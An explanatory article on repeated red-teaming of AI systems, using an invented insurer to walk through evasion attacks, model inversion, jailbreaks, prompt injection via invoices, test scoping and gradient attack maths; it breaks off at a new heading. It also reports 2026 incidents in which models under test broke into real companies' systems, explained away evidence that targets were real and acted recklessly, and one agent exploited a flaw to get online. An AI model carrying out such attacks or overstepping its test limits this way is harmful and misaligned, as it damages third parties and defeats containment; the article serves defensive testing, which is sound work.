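# Repeated adversarial testing of AI systems: evasion, model inversion and jailbreaks over a system's life

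## What simulated attacks on AI systems are, and why they are repeated

Adversarial testing of an AI system means attacking it on purpose, with its owner's permission, to find failures before a real attacker does. The people who play the attacker, and any programs that help them, are called the red team. Organisations run such tests on image classifiers, face-recognition systems and chatbots. They need to repeat the tests because a result holds only for the version tested and the attacks the testers knew at the time. Red teams simulate attacks such as evasion, model inversion and jailbreaking.

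An invented insurer can illustrate the three attacks. It uses a classifier to flag doctored claim photos. To check that the person logging in is the policyholder, it uses a face-verification model that it trained on photographs of 12,000 customers. Its customer assistant, built on a language model that another company hosts, can look up policies and issue small refunds.

### How a model turns an input into an output

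The photo classifier and the face model are predictive models, which take an input and return a label or a score. To build the classifier, the insurer's engineers collect old claim photos that investigators have labelled genuine or doctored, and run a training program over them. The program adjusts the model's weights, the millions of numbers inside it, to reduce a measure of error on the labelled examples. After training, the weights stay fixed. The model receives a new photo as a grid of pixel values, combines those values with its weights, and returns a score, say 0.83 for "doctored". Photos that score above a threshold go to an investigator. In effect, training draws a boundary through the space of all possible photos, and that boundary need not match the one a person would draw.

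A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of internet text. They then fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote and on human judgements of which answers are better, partly to curb harmful outputs. The model therefore learns to refuse requests after it has already gained abilities from the earlier training. The insurer also adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that its software places before each customer's message.

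The model receives the system prompt, the customer's message and any policy document the assistant looks up as one run of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many security holes in language-model applications to this mixing of data with instructions. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

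What an attacker can do depends on which of these parts they can reach. A claimant controls the photo they upload. Anyone with a login can send images to the face model and record its answers, which the taxonomy calls query access. A garage that emails a repair invoice controls something the assistant will read. The weights are harder to reach, though an insider or a thief might copy them, and anyone can get them if the developer has published them. Some attackers act earlier and tamper with the training data, which is a separate family of attack called poisoning.

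An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights, while one with black-box access sees only its answers to queries. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" more broadly, to mean full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and recognise a range of grey-box cases in between. Testers assume white-box access when they want to know what a worst-case attacker could do.

Keeping the weights secret gives a model only limited protection. An attacker can train a substitute model, use full access to it to develop an attack, and then try that attack on the real target. Black-box attacks that query the target directly also now need fewer queries, and the best recent ones against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000. The insurer rents the language model behind its assistant, so its own red team has only black-box access too. The team knows little more than a customer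 does, apart from the wording of the system prompt and how the tools connect.

### Three attacks and what each violates

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Suppose a claimant has painted a dent onto a photo of an undamaged car door, and the insurer's classifier would flag the photo. The claimant slightly changes some pixel values, which lowers the classifier's score below the threshold for flagging, though the picture looks the same to an investigator. The attack makes the insurer's decision incorrect, and it is classed as an integrity violation in the taxonomy.

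Real attacks are often cruder than that. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me, which several US state agencies relied on when paying unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study that found 100 adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring. A red team that tested only calculated changes to pixels would have missed all of these attacks.

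Model inversion uses a model's outputs or weights to reconstruct information about its training data. Suppose the insurer's face model treats each customer as a separate class. An attacker starts from a generic face, repeatedly alters it to raise the match score for one policyholder, and ends up with a likeness of someone they have never seen. This violates confidentiality. NIST classifies model inversion as data reconstruction, which is a type of privacy compromise. According to its taxonomy, inversion produces a representative of a class that is similar to the training images, but cannot directly recover the images themselves. That limit would be enough to protect privacy in a model that sorts cats from dogs, but it offers less protection when a class contains only one person, because the representative is then a likeness of that person. Membership inference has the smaller aim of determining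 whether a particular record was in the training data. At the insurer, a positive result would reveal that the person is a customer.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are any measures against misuse, including refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring. For example, the assistant refuses when a customer asks plainly for a false account of a burglary. The customer then presents the request as fiction, builds up the scene over several messages, and gets a statement ready to paste into a claim form. The customer has bypassed the rules of use, although the insurer has not yet made a wrong decision and no secret has leaked. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works only once.

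For predictive systems, the taxonomy lists three attacker goals: disrupting availability, integrity or privacy. For generative systems it adds a fourth, misuse enablement, to cover attacks of this kind. It classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user. The insurer will probably care more about an attacker talking the assistant into a refund it should not pay. NIST classes this separately, as an integrity violation, because it manipulates the model's tools, even where the same wording would achieve both the jailbreak and the refund.

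Prompt injection usually comes from a third party. For example, a garage might hide instructions in its invoice, and the model processing the invoice follows them. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, but they also use "prompt injection" for some attacks by the user, so two test reports that mention the term may describe different attacks. The terms are also likely to change, since NIST plans to update the taxonomy annually.

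### Where the practice comes from

People tested computer security by attacking their own systems long before they had AI products. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described "tiger teams" that set out to demonstrate how insecure commercial systems were. Anderson criticised the method because the results depended heavily on who was on the team, and fixing the flaws a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team failed to break in, the only conclusion was that "the security state of the system is unknown". At the time, no tiger team was known to have failed.

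Two decades later, Weissman (1995) set out a method for the practice in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*. He defined penetration testing for the US Navy as a "pseudo-enemy attack by a friendly evaluation team". It looks for unspecified capabilities that an intruder could exploit, whereas functional testing confirms that a product's advertised security controls work. Weissman's procedure was to hypothesise flaws, confirm them, generalise from each one, and then eliminate them. He scorned "hack and patch" because an attacker needs only one flaw, while the vendor has to fix them all. Companies later extended penetration testing from machines to staff, sending them staged phishing emails to see who would click.

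Adversarial machine learning, the academic study of attacks on trained models, developed separately. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to a 1988 paper and to 2004 work on getting messages past spam filters. The field grew rapidly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to generate adversarial examples. They used the model's gradients, which measure how its output changes as each part of the input changes. Researchers produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024 alone.

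Conventional and AI red teaming have overlapped less than one would expect. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the conventional teams had exploited an AI component. All the AI teams had, but none reported the groundwork that penetration testers treat as routine, such as agreeing terms before the engagement or scanning the system for weak points. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, similarly argue that red teaming began in the military as an exercise in critical thinking but has shrunk to a hunt for flaws in single models, and neglects the people and systems around them. This neglect matters in practice, because a fraudster who discovers that the insurer's claims portal accepts the same photo twice has no need to fool the model by altering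 pixels.

### What changes when the target is a trained model

Ordinary software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a missing check on what a user types. A programmer can usually find the faulty line and correct it. A trained model's behaviour comes from all its weights together, so there is no single line to correct, and its developers often cannot explain why a particular input made it fail.

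A test can also miss a failure by chance. The software around a language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same jailbreak may fail nine times and work on the tenth. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is specific to a session and may not be reproducible. They suggest taking a typical value over many runs. A classifier normally gives the same photo the same score every time, but no test can try every possible photo, so testers can't be sure which ones the classifier will get wrong.

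Fixes are rarely complete. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have studied adversarial examples on image classifiers for over a decade with little progress on robustness. One group of researchers got round 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. A theoretical result for language models suggests that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, so training that only makes the behaviour rarer can't rule out every attack. AI systems differ from software only in degree, though. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix either, and the industry has coped by blocking known exploits and making others harder to carry out.

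An update can also reopen a vulnerability that an earlier fix had closed. Retraining or fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and nothing ensures that the earlier fix survives. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware, by storing its weights at lower precision, can also weaken its resistance to attack, according to Vassilev and colleagues. In a related case, researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues blame poor coordination. A known vulnerability appearing in another company's model is weaker evidence than a fix failing within one product, but it is reason enough to rerun old attacks on any new model. The insurer's assistant is especially exposed to this risk because the hosting company can change the underlying model while the insurer changes nothing.

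### Tests, benchmarks and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can run on any model. JailbreakBench and HarmBench measure how easily a model can be jailbroken, and AgentDojo covers prompt injection against models that use tools. Fixed tasks make scores comparable across models and over time, but they become outdated, developers can tune a model to them, and no public benchmark contains the insurer's refund rules. Srivastava and colleagues cite ASTRAL, which generates new test prompts automatically and uncovered substantially more unsafe behaviour than static test suites did.

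Adversarial testers start from a particular system and an attacker's goal, and change tactics as they learn. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main objective of this testing as coverage of everything harmful a system might do, but says the practice lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. Adversarial testing overlaps with benchmarking in the regression suite, a stored set of past attacks that a team runs again after every change. The suite is in effect a private benchmark, and like other benchmarks it becomes outdated unless someone keeps adding to it.

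An audit checks a system against stated requirements at a stated date, and usually ends in a verdict. Adversarial testing can supply some of the evidence. For example, the US military's rating scheme for secure computers gave a product one of the higher ratings only if penetration testers found no security flaws. By Anderson's reasoning, passing that test meant little on its own, and evaluators also considered design documents and other evidence. The verdict applied to the product as it was when tested. Weissman listed penetration testing for maintaining ratings as one of the field's open issues.

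### Why one test is not enough

The system changes whenever the insurer retrains its classifier on new claims, rewrites a system prompt, or gives the assistant another tool, and nobody has yet attacked the new version. Srivastava and colleagues, who work at the IT services company Infosys, conclude that red teaming has to be cyclical, above all when an application's structure changes. They offer this as a judgement without experimental evidence, but Vassilev and colleagues reach much the same view. They write that evaluations measure vulnerability "at a particular moment in time" and may underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could find. They recommend continuing to evaluate after deployment.

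An assistant that resisted every known technique in spring may face a new one by autumn, even if its weights have not changed, because attackers keep learning. Crescendo, a jailbreak that begins with harmless-looking questions and escalates over several turns, was first carried out by hand. Its inventors then automated it by having a second language model write the prompts. Some attacks that researchers develop on models with published weights also work on closed models.

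The tools are also getting cheaper. Garak and PyRIT, two programs for finding such weaknesses, are open source. In automated red teaming, one model writes attacks, a second receives them and a third judges which succeeded. The loop needs only query access, and no person has to refine the prompts. Sinha and colleagues argue that open tools have favoured defenders in conventional security because vendors can use them to find and patch holes before release. That argument applies only partly to AI, since the same paper describes many AI vulnerabilities as unpatchable. Cheap tools still let the insurer attack its own assistant far more often than it could afford to with people alone, but they also make the same attacks affordable for a fraudster.

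## Deciding what to test, against which attacker, and under what rules

Before writing any attacks, a red team has to decide what it will attack, which attacker it will imitate, what counts as success and when to stop. AISI Japan's official *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) puts this planning before the attacks and the final report. A poor choice is hard to correct later because the team won't find flaws in components it left out of the plan.

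### Listing the components and the harm they could do

The insurer starts by listing every component that contains a model. The photo classifier, the face-verification model and the customer assistant are obvious. An engineer finds two more by tracing what happens to a customer's message. The hosting company runs a filter over everything the assistant reads and writes, and a small search model picks which policy documents to give the language model. An attacker can probe these two as well, even though the insurer didn't build them.

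The team then writes down what each component can reveal or do. The photo classifier sends its score only to staff, so a claimant learns little from it, but one wrong score can cost the insurer a whole claim. The face model opens accounts and returns a match score at every attempt, which gives an attacker useful feedback. The assistant can read names, addresses and claim histories, and can refund up to £50 without a person's approval.

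Somebody has to read the code for the assistant's tools. The policy lookup might check that the logged-in customer owns the policy, or it might accept any policy number the model supplies. If it accepts any number, a customer who manipulates the model can read a stranger's policy. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on language models that use tools, advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Ordinary software should therefore check the model's output before anything acts on it. The survey also covers "denial of cash", an easily overlooked attack. The insurer pays the hosting company for every token, so an attacker could run up a large bill without stealing anything.

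Once the list is done, the team can start from the harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which describes the red team at Microsoft, where they work. The insurer's worst outcomes are paying a false claim, letting a stranger into an account, exposing a customer's face or policy, and paying refunds it doesn't owe.

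A model's capabilities also affect which attacks are worth testing. Some attackers hide instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. A small model that can't read base64 won't follow them, so testing it that way would probably waste time. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, found that the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, and they think this may also make a model easier to jailbreak. The insurer should therefore review which attacks to test whenever the hosting company upgrades the assistant's model, even if the new model is better in every other way.

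### Naming the attackers

The team needs to know what each attacker can reach, what they know how to do, what they can spend and how many times they can try, because "a hacker" is too vague to test against. The insurer settles on five attackers.

| Attacker | Access | Skill | Budget | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious customer | Own login | Copies prompts from forums | Spare time | A few dozen messages |
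| Fraudster | Own login and own claims | Edits photos well, knows no machine learning | A few hundred pounds | About 30 photos, over three claims |
| Criminal group | 200 stolen or fake logins | One member writes attack programs | £20,000 | 100,000 queries in a month |
| Insider | Weights of the photo and face models, and the system prompt | Trained engineer | The employer's computers | Unlimited, on a copy |
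| Dishonest garage | Invoices that the assistant reads | Copies known prompt injections | Almost nothing | One per repair |

These figures are invented, but a real insurer could estimate its own from past fraud cases and login records. The last column often determines whether an attack matters. A black-box attack that needs several hundred queries is beyond the fraudster, who gets 30 photos and never sees a score. The criminal group could make that many queries, but it too would have to infer the classifier's output from whether a claim went through. It would not have to do this with the face model, which returns a score every time.

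The garage is on the list because of Dehghantanha's five classes of attacker: outsiders with no special access, people who control content the system reads, insiders, people who tamper with the system's components before delivery, and people who have taken over a connected service such as an email account. A garage never logs in, so a team that only went through its list of users would miss it. The insurer leaves out tampering with the language model itself, since only the hosting company could test for that.

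A chatbot can give a dangerous answer to someone who never tried to trick it, so Bullwinkel and colleagues also take the role of ordinary users in their tests, including people in distress. They think such an answer is probably worse than the same answer given to someone who worked to get it. The insurer might reasonably add a test in the role of a customer whose house has just burned down.

### Writing the rules for success and for stopping

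The team writes a success rule for each test before it starts. Otherwise, testers who have spent a week on an attack will be tempted to count a near miss, and managers who dislike a result will be tempted to argue that it wasn't a success. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies a similar idea in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. It argues that clear problem statements have driven progress elsewhere in machine learning and should do the same for safeguards, and it offers developers a template for their assessments.

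A good rule describes something the team can check. For the refund tool, the insurer looks for an entry in the test payment system's log rather than relying on what the assistant writes, because a language model can announce a refund without calling the tool. That would also be a fault, but no money would have moved.

The completed scope looks like this.

| Component | Attacker | Access | Attack class | Success rule | Left out, and why |
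|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier | Fraudster | Uploads photos, sees only whether the claim is paid | Evasion | Within 30 photos, a doctored one scores below the threshold and two investigators, not told which are doctored, accept it | Poisoning of the training data, which needs a separate test lasting several retrainings |
| Photo classifier | Insider | Weights | Evasion | The same, with unlimited attempts on a copy and one final upload | How the insider copies the weights, which the company's ordinary security tests cover |
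| Face model | Criminal group | Logins and a camera | Evasion | Within five tries, the team logs in as a volunteer using a picture, mask or deepfake | Made-to-measure silicone masks, too expensive this year |
| Face model | Criminal group | Match scores, up to 100,000 queries | Model inversion | Judges pick the right person out of ten for at least 15 of 50 volunteers (guessing would give about 5) | The other 11,950 customers, who have not agreed to it |
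| Assistant | Curious customer | Own login | Jailbreak | The assistant writes a false account of a loss that a claims handler would accept | Requests about weapons or malware, which the hosting company tests |
| Assistant and its tools | Fraudster | Own login | Jailbreak aimed at the tools | The log shows a refund that the rules forbid, or a lookup of someone else's policy | Refunds above £50, which need a person's approval |
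| Assistant and its tools | Dishonest garage | Invoices | Prompt injection | The log shows a tool call that the customer did not ask for | Breaking into a real garage's email, which belongs to someone else |

Without the last column, a manager reading the results a year later could easily mistake a missing test for a passed one. The column also makes weak excuses for skipping a test easier to spot. "Too expensive this year" is a fair reason to skip silicone masks, but the insurer should reconsider it if fraudsters start using them.

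Each row also needs a stopping rule. The insurer's team stops when it has used up the attacker's attempts, or when an attack has worked and the team has repeated it ten times to see how reliable it is. Stopping at the first success would save money but distort the figures. A team that stopped after succeeding on its fourth try would report a success rate of 25%, even if the attack works only one time in fifty. When nothing works, the team should write "no success in 30 photos, two testers, three days" rather than "secure", in keeping with Anderson's old warning about tiger teams.

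Under a separate emergency rule, all testing stops if anyone sees a real customer's data where there should be none, a real payment, or traffic leaving the test environment. The team then calls a named person who has the authority to shut the system down.

### The model alone or the whole system

The team can attack the language model on its own or the assistant as customers meet it, with its filters, rate limits and tools. Suppose the team makes 100 requests for a false burglary story, and the model alone complies with 30 of them and the full assistant with 2. Testing the full assistant shows the insurer what a customer can get out of it today. Testing the model alone shows how much the insurer depends on the hosting company's filter, and what to expect if a customer finds a way round it. It is also better for choosing between two models, since a good filter can hide the difference between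 them.

Rate limits show why neither result is enough. An attack that takes 5,000 queries may work well on the model alone. If the live system allows each login 50 messages a day, a single customer would need 100 days to carry it out, and the insurer could reasonably ignore the attack. But the criminal group can spread the same queries over 200 logins and finish in half a day.

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack developed against the model alone may fail against the product, and that a team that ignores the filters, databases and other software around the model will probably miss serious weaknesses. If the insurer can afford only one test, it should test the whole system, because that is what customers and fraudsters use.

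### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

The best-known argument for testing whole systems comes from a paper by the same Microsoft team. Microsoft set up the team in 2018, and between 2021 and October 2024 the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products. For each attack, the testers record the system, the person they are imitating, the techniques used, the weakness they exploited and the resulting harm. The paper draws eight lessons from this work and describes five cases.

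"Basic" techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks take a lot of computation and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. An attacker may also find an easier way in through a part of the product other than the model.

In one case the testers attacked a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused when they typed a request for illegal content but often complied when they put the instructions in the image. In another operation they chained several weaknesses. They used handwritten prompt injections in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, got the model to write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data. A third target, a video-processing service, had an outdated component that let an attacker reach internal systems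 with a malicious video file, without having to fool a model.

These findings come from experience rather than a controlled experiment. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how often each technique succeeded, or any trial that gave simple and gradient-based attacks the same targets and budget. Simple attacks may account for many of the successes partly because the testers tried them more. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a handful of cases chosen from more than 80 operations at one company. These cases involve generative products, so they are more relevant to the insurer's assistant than to its classifier or face model. For classifiers, the phishing-page study described earlier, which Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite, is better evidence.

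Still, the advice is sensible for a team with limited time. The insurer's testers should spend their first days on simple attacks against the complete system. They can save gradient-based attacks for when they simulate the insider, who would have the weights.

### How scope goes wrong

A team that has a good tool for sending text prompts will tend to test text. If Microsoft's testers had tried only text on the image-and-text model, they would have seen mostly refusals and reported a fairly safe model. The insurer receives invoices as scanned pages, so a test that pastes invoice text into the chat window skips the route a dishonest garage would use. The team should write the scope before looking for tools. Where no tool exists, it can test by hand or record the gap.

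Connected tools drop out of scope because another department owns them. For example, the AI team may test the assistant and the payments team may test the refund service, but nobody tests what happens when the assistant calls the refund service with a strange amount. Such connections between assistants and tools are often weak. Dehghantanha cites one study that found 19 flaws that let attackers run their own code, across 11 frameworks for connecting language models to tools.

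The insurer may also give its testers less access than real attackers have. An outside firm typically gets one login and two weeks, while the criminal group has 200 logins and no deadline. If the firm doesn't get the system prompt, it may spend half its time guessing at text any insider could copy in a minute. If its attacks then fail, that shows little about whether an insider's would.

Security departments have reason to limit access, since any account they hand out could be stolen. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends giving outside testers only the access they need, and only for a limited time. Testing can still be realistic under these limits. The insurer can give the firm 200 logins and the system prompt on a copy of the assistant, then close everything on the last day. RUSI also wants developers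 and evaluators to use the same terms for levels of access. That would make test reports easier to compare, because "no successful attack" means little if the reader doesn't know what the testers could reach.

### Rules of engagement

Before testing starts, the insurer and its testers agree in writing on the systems, the dates, the permitted techniques, who may take part and who hears first about a serious finding. Someone with authority over the systems must sign the agreement. The insurer can give permission for its own portal and models, but not for the hosting company's computers, so it also needs that company's written consent. It would need this consent even if it had a legal duty to test its own system.

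The tests should run on a copy of the system, cut off from the live one. The copy holds invented customers and policies, because a successful attack would otherwise expose real customers' records to the testers. The invented records should be realistic. If every test customer is called Test Person and owns one car, the assistant may behave differently than it would with a real account that has three policies and an open dispute.

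The insurer can't test for model inversion with invented data or a model trained on other people, because it needs to know whether an attacker can recover the faces of the customers its own model was trained on. It asks its staff instead, and fifty employees who are also policyholders, and whose photographs are in the training set, agree to be targets. The testers try to reconstruct only those faces. Staff may find it hard to refuse an employer, so the insurer should recruit through someone other than their managers and let volunteers withdraw.

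A successful test produces material that can itself do harm. A reconstructed face is personal data, and a working jailbreak is useful to anyone who finds it. The insurer keeps both in an encrypted store that only the team can open, sets a date for deleting them, and circulates reports that describe an attack without reproducing it. The rules should also forbid any attempt to generate sexual images of children without specific legal authority, because making or possessing them is illegal in most countries and good intentions may be no defence.

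Testers may also spend weeks reading cruel or disturbing text. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that red teams need mental health support and procedures that let people step away when they have to. The insurer's testers will mostly read false burglary stories, but playing the customer in distress is harder, and the insurer shouldn't give that work to one person for the whole test.

Outside researchers who find a flaw uninvited have none of this protection. Jailbreaking the assistant probably breaks its terms of use, and they risk being banned, sued or even prosecuted under laws against hacking. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and because it concerns security flaws, a researcher who only gets a chatbot to write something hateful can't be sure it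 applies. A company can offer more protection by publishing a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith within stated limits. The insurer could promise this for its own portal, but unless the hosting company did the same, a researcher who relied on the insurer's promise could still lose access to the model.

### Checking the test environment itself

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' computer systems. The incidents happened during hacking exercises against made-up companies, in environments run by an outside testing firm, Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models they had no internet access, but the machines were online and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had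 noticed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar incident, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports three involving Google's Gemini. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Anthropic and Meta from an earlier case at OpenAI, where an AI agent got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

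The mistakes were ordinary. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers had made up a company name that turned out to match a real web domain. Models targeted the real site in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so spot checks of the logs would almost certainly have missed it. Irregular now wants testers to recheck an environment before every run, because someone can register a matching domain at any time. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the AI companies had not monitored the tests as they ran.

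Poor agreement on the rules seems to have contributed. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A similar problem arose in a British government test that did give models internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI (2026) reports that the prompt specified which networks the models were allowed to attack but not how they were allowed to use the internet, and some models went beyond what the testers had intended.

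Anthropic at first blamed the incidents almost entirely on the test set-up, but it revised that view in September after a closer investigation. It concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It had also found a fourth incident, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A test environment therefore has to contain the model even when the model behaves badly. This matters most when testers have switched off the usual safeguards to see what the model alone can do, as they had in these exercises.

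Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside testers. Hacking tests run without internet access by default, and testers verify this before each evaluation. They first have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and they confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target is more likely to look elsewhere. The prompt states the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, because such facts may be wrong. A live monitor ends any run that breaks the limits. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that one breach isn't enough to reach the internet, and plans for continuous simulated attacks on the company's own research environment.

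The insurer's assistant won't hack anyone in a test about refunds, but its tools move money and could be connected to the wrong system. Before the first run, an engineer tries to reach the internet from the test machine, which should fail. She also issues a one-penny refund and checks that no money has left the real bank account. The invented garage gets an email address ending in ".example", which nobody can register, so a stray message can't reach a real business. She repeats the checks whenever someone changes the test environment.

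## Testing for evasion: can altered inputs cause wrong decisions?

Once the test environment has been checked, the insurer's team can test the photo classifier. The engineers already know how often it is right about ordinary photos. An evasion test measures robust accuracy, the share of photos the classifier still gets right after testers alter them to fool it. This figure depends on how much the testers may alter each photo and how well they search for alterations that fool the classifier. A poor search makes a weak classifier look strong, so most of the effort in a good test goes into the search.

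### The attack as an optimisation problem

The measure of error that training reduces is called the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the photo to increase it. Call the photo's pixel values *x*, the correct label *y*, the loss *L* and the change to the photo *d*. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{d}\; L(x+d,\,y)\quad\text{with}\quad |d_i|\le e\ \text{for every } i$$

where *dᵢ* is the change to a single pixel value and *e* is the most that any value may move. Without the limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could swap the doctored photo for a picture of another car. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this formula for defence as well. The developer trains the model to keep the attacker's best result low, a repair known as adversarial training.

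A colour photo stores three values per pixel, each from 0 to 255, so testers usually write *e* as a fraction of 255. The usual limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 of the full range, because the digits are almost black and white and stay legible under much bigger changes. These limits cap the change to each value separately and are called L-infinity limits. Some tests instead use an L2 limit, which caps the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and so lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily.

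Testers choose these limits so that the altered photo looks the same to a person, but they are a rough substitute for human judgement. Cropping a photo changes most of its pixel values by far more than 8/255, yet an investigator would consider a cropped photo normal.

### One step: the gradient-sign attack

The gradient of the loss has one entry for each pixel value. The entry *gᵢ* measures how fast the loss rises as that value rises. For small changes the loss behaves almost like a straight line:

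$$L(x+d)\approx L(x)+g_1d_1+g_2d_2+g_3d_3+\dots$$

The attacker can maximise each term separately. Where *gᵢ* is positive, they raise the pixel value by the full *e*, and where it is negative they lower it by *e*. That gives

$$d_i = e\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$$

and the loss rises by about *e* times the sum of the sizes of all the *gᵢ*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this as the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because the calculation that engineers already use in training gives the whole gradient at once.

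A linear model shows why small changes to the inputs can change a decision. Suppose a classifier has three inputs with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and calls a photo doctored when the weighted sum is above zero. One photo scores 1.2. An attacker lowers the first and third inputs by *e* and raises the second by *e*, which reduces the score by 2*e* + 0.5*e* + *e* = 3.5*e*. The decision flips once *e* passes 1.2/3.5, or about 0.34. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, that is a third of the range, which anyone would notice.

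Now suppose the classifier has 10,000 inputs with a weight of only 0.01 each, and again a score of 1.2. Each input can move the score by only 0.01*e*, but together they can move it by 100*e*, so *e* = 0.012 is enough. That is about 3/255, a change few people would see. Goodfellow and colleagues give the maximum change in the score as *e* × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs. With the same limit on each pixel, the score can therefore be changed more in larger pictures.

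Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If the attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each of the 10,000 inputs by 0.012, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.012, a hundredth of what the attack needs. A supplier who has tested a classifier on grainy photos has therefore learned very little about its resistance to attacks.

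For a linear model, the gradient-sign attack finds the exact worst-case change to an input within a set limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and with a limit of 0.25 the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network in the same experiments misclassified 89.4% of altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, so the insurer can't rely on low confidence scores to reveal an attack.

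One argument is that neural networks are vulnerable to altered inputs because they behave so linearly, but this is probably only part of the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, reports experiments in which networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The attack still works, but a single step in a straight line can fail to cause a wrong decision.

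### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1}=P\big(x_t+a\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_t)\big)$$

Here *xₜ* is the photo after *t* steps, *gₜ* is the gradient at that point and *a* is the step size. The projection, *P*, brings any pixel value that differs from the original by more than *e* back within that limit. Testers usually run the search from several random starting points within the limit, because a single run may get stuck.

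Attacks with more steps can reveal more errors. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and then tested it with a limit of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about ten points. On MNIST, increasing both steps and restarts, from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts, lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

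"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that projected gradient descent (PGD), run from 100,000 random starting points on individual pictures, produced tightly clustered final losses. The paper therefore conjectures that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Later attacks have often done somewhat better in practice, so testers no longer rely on PGD alone.

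### Attacking without the weights

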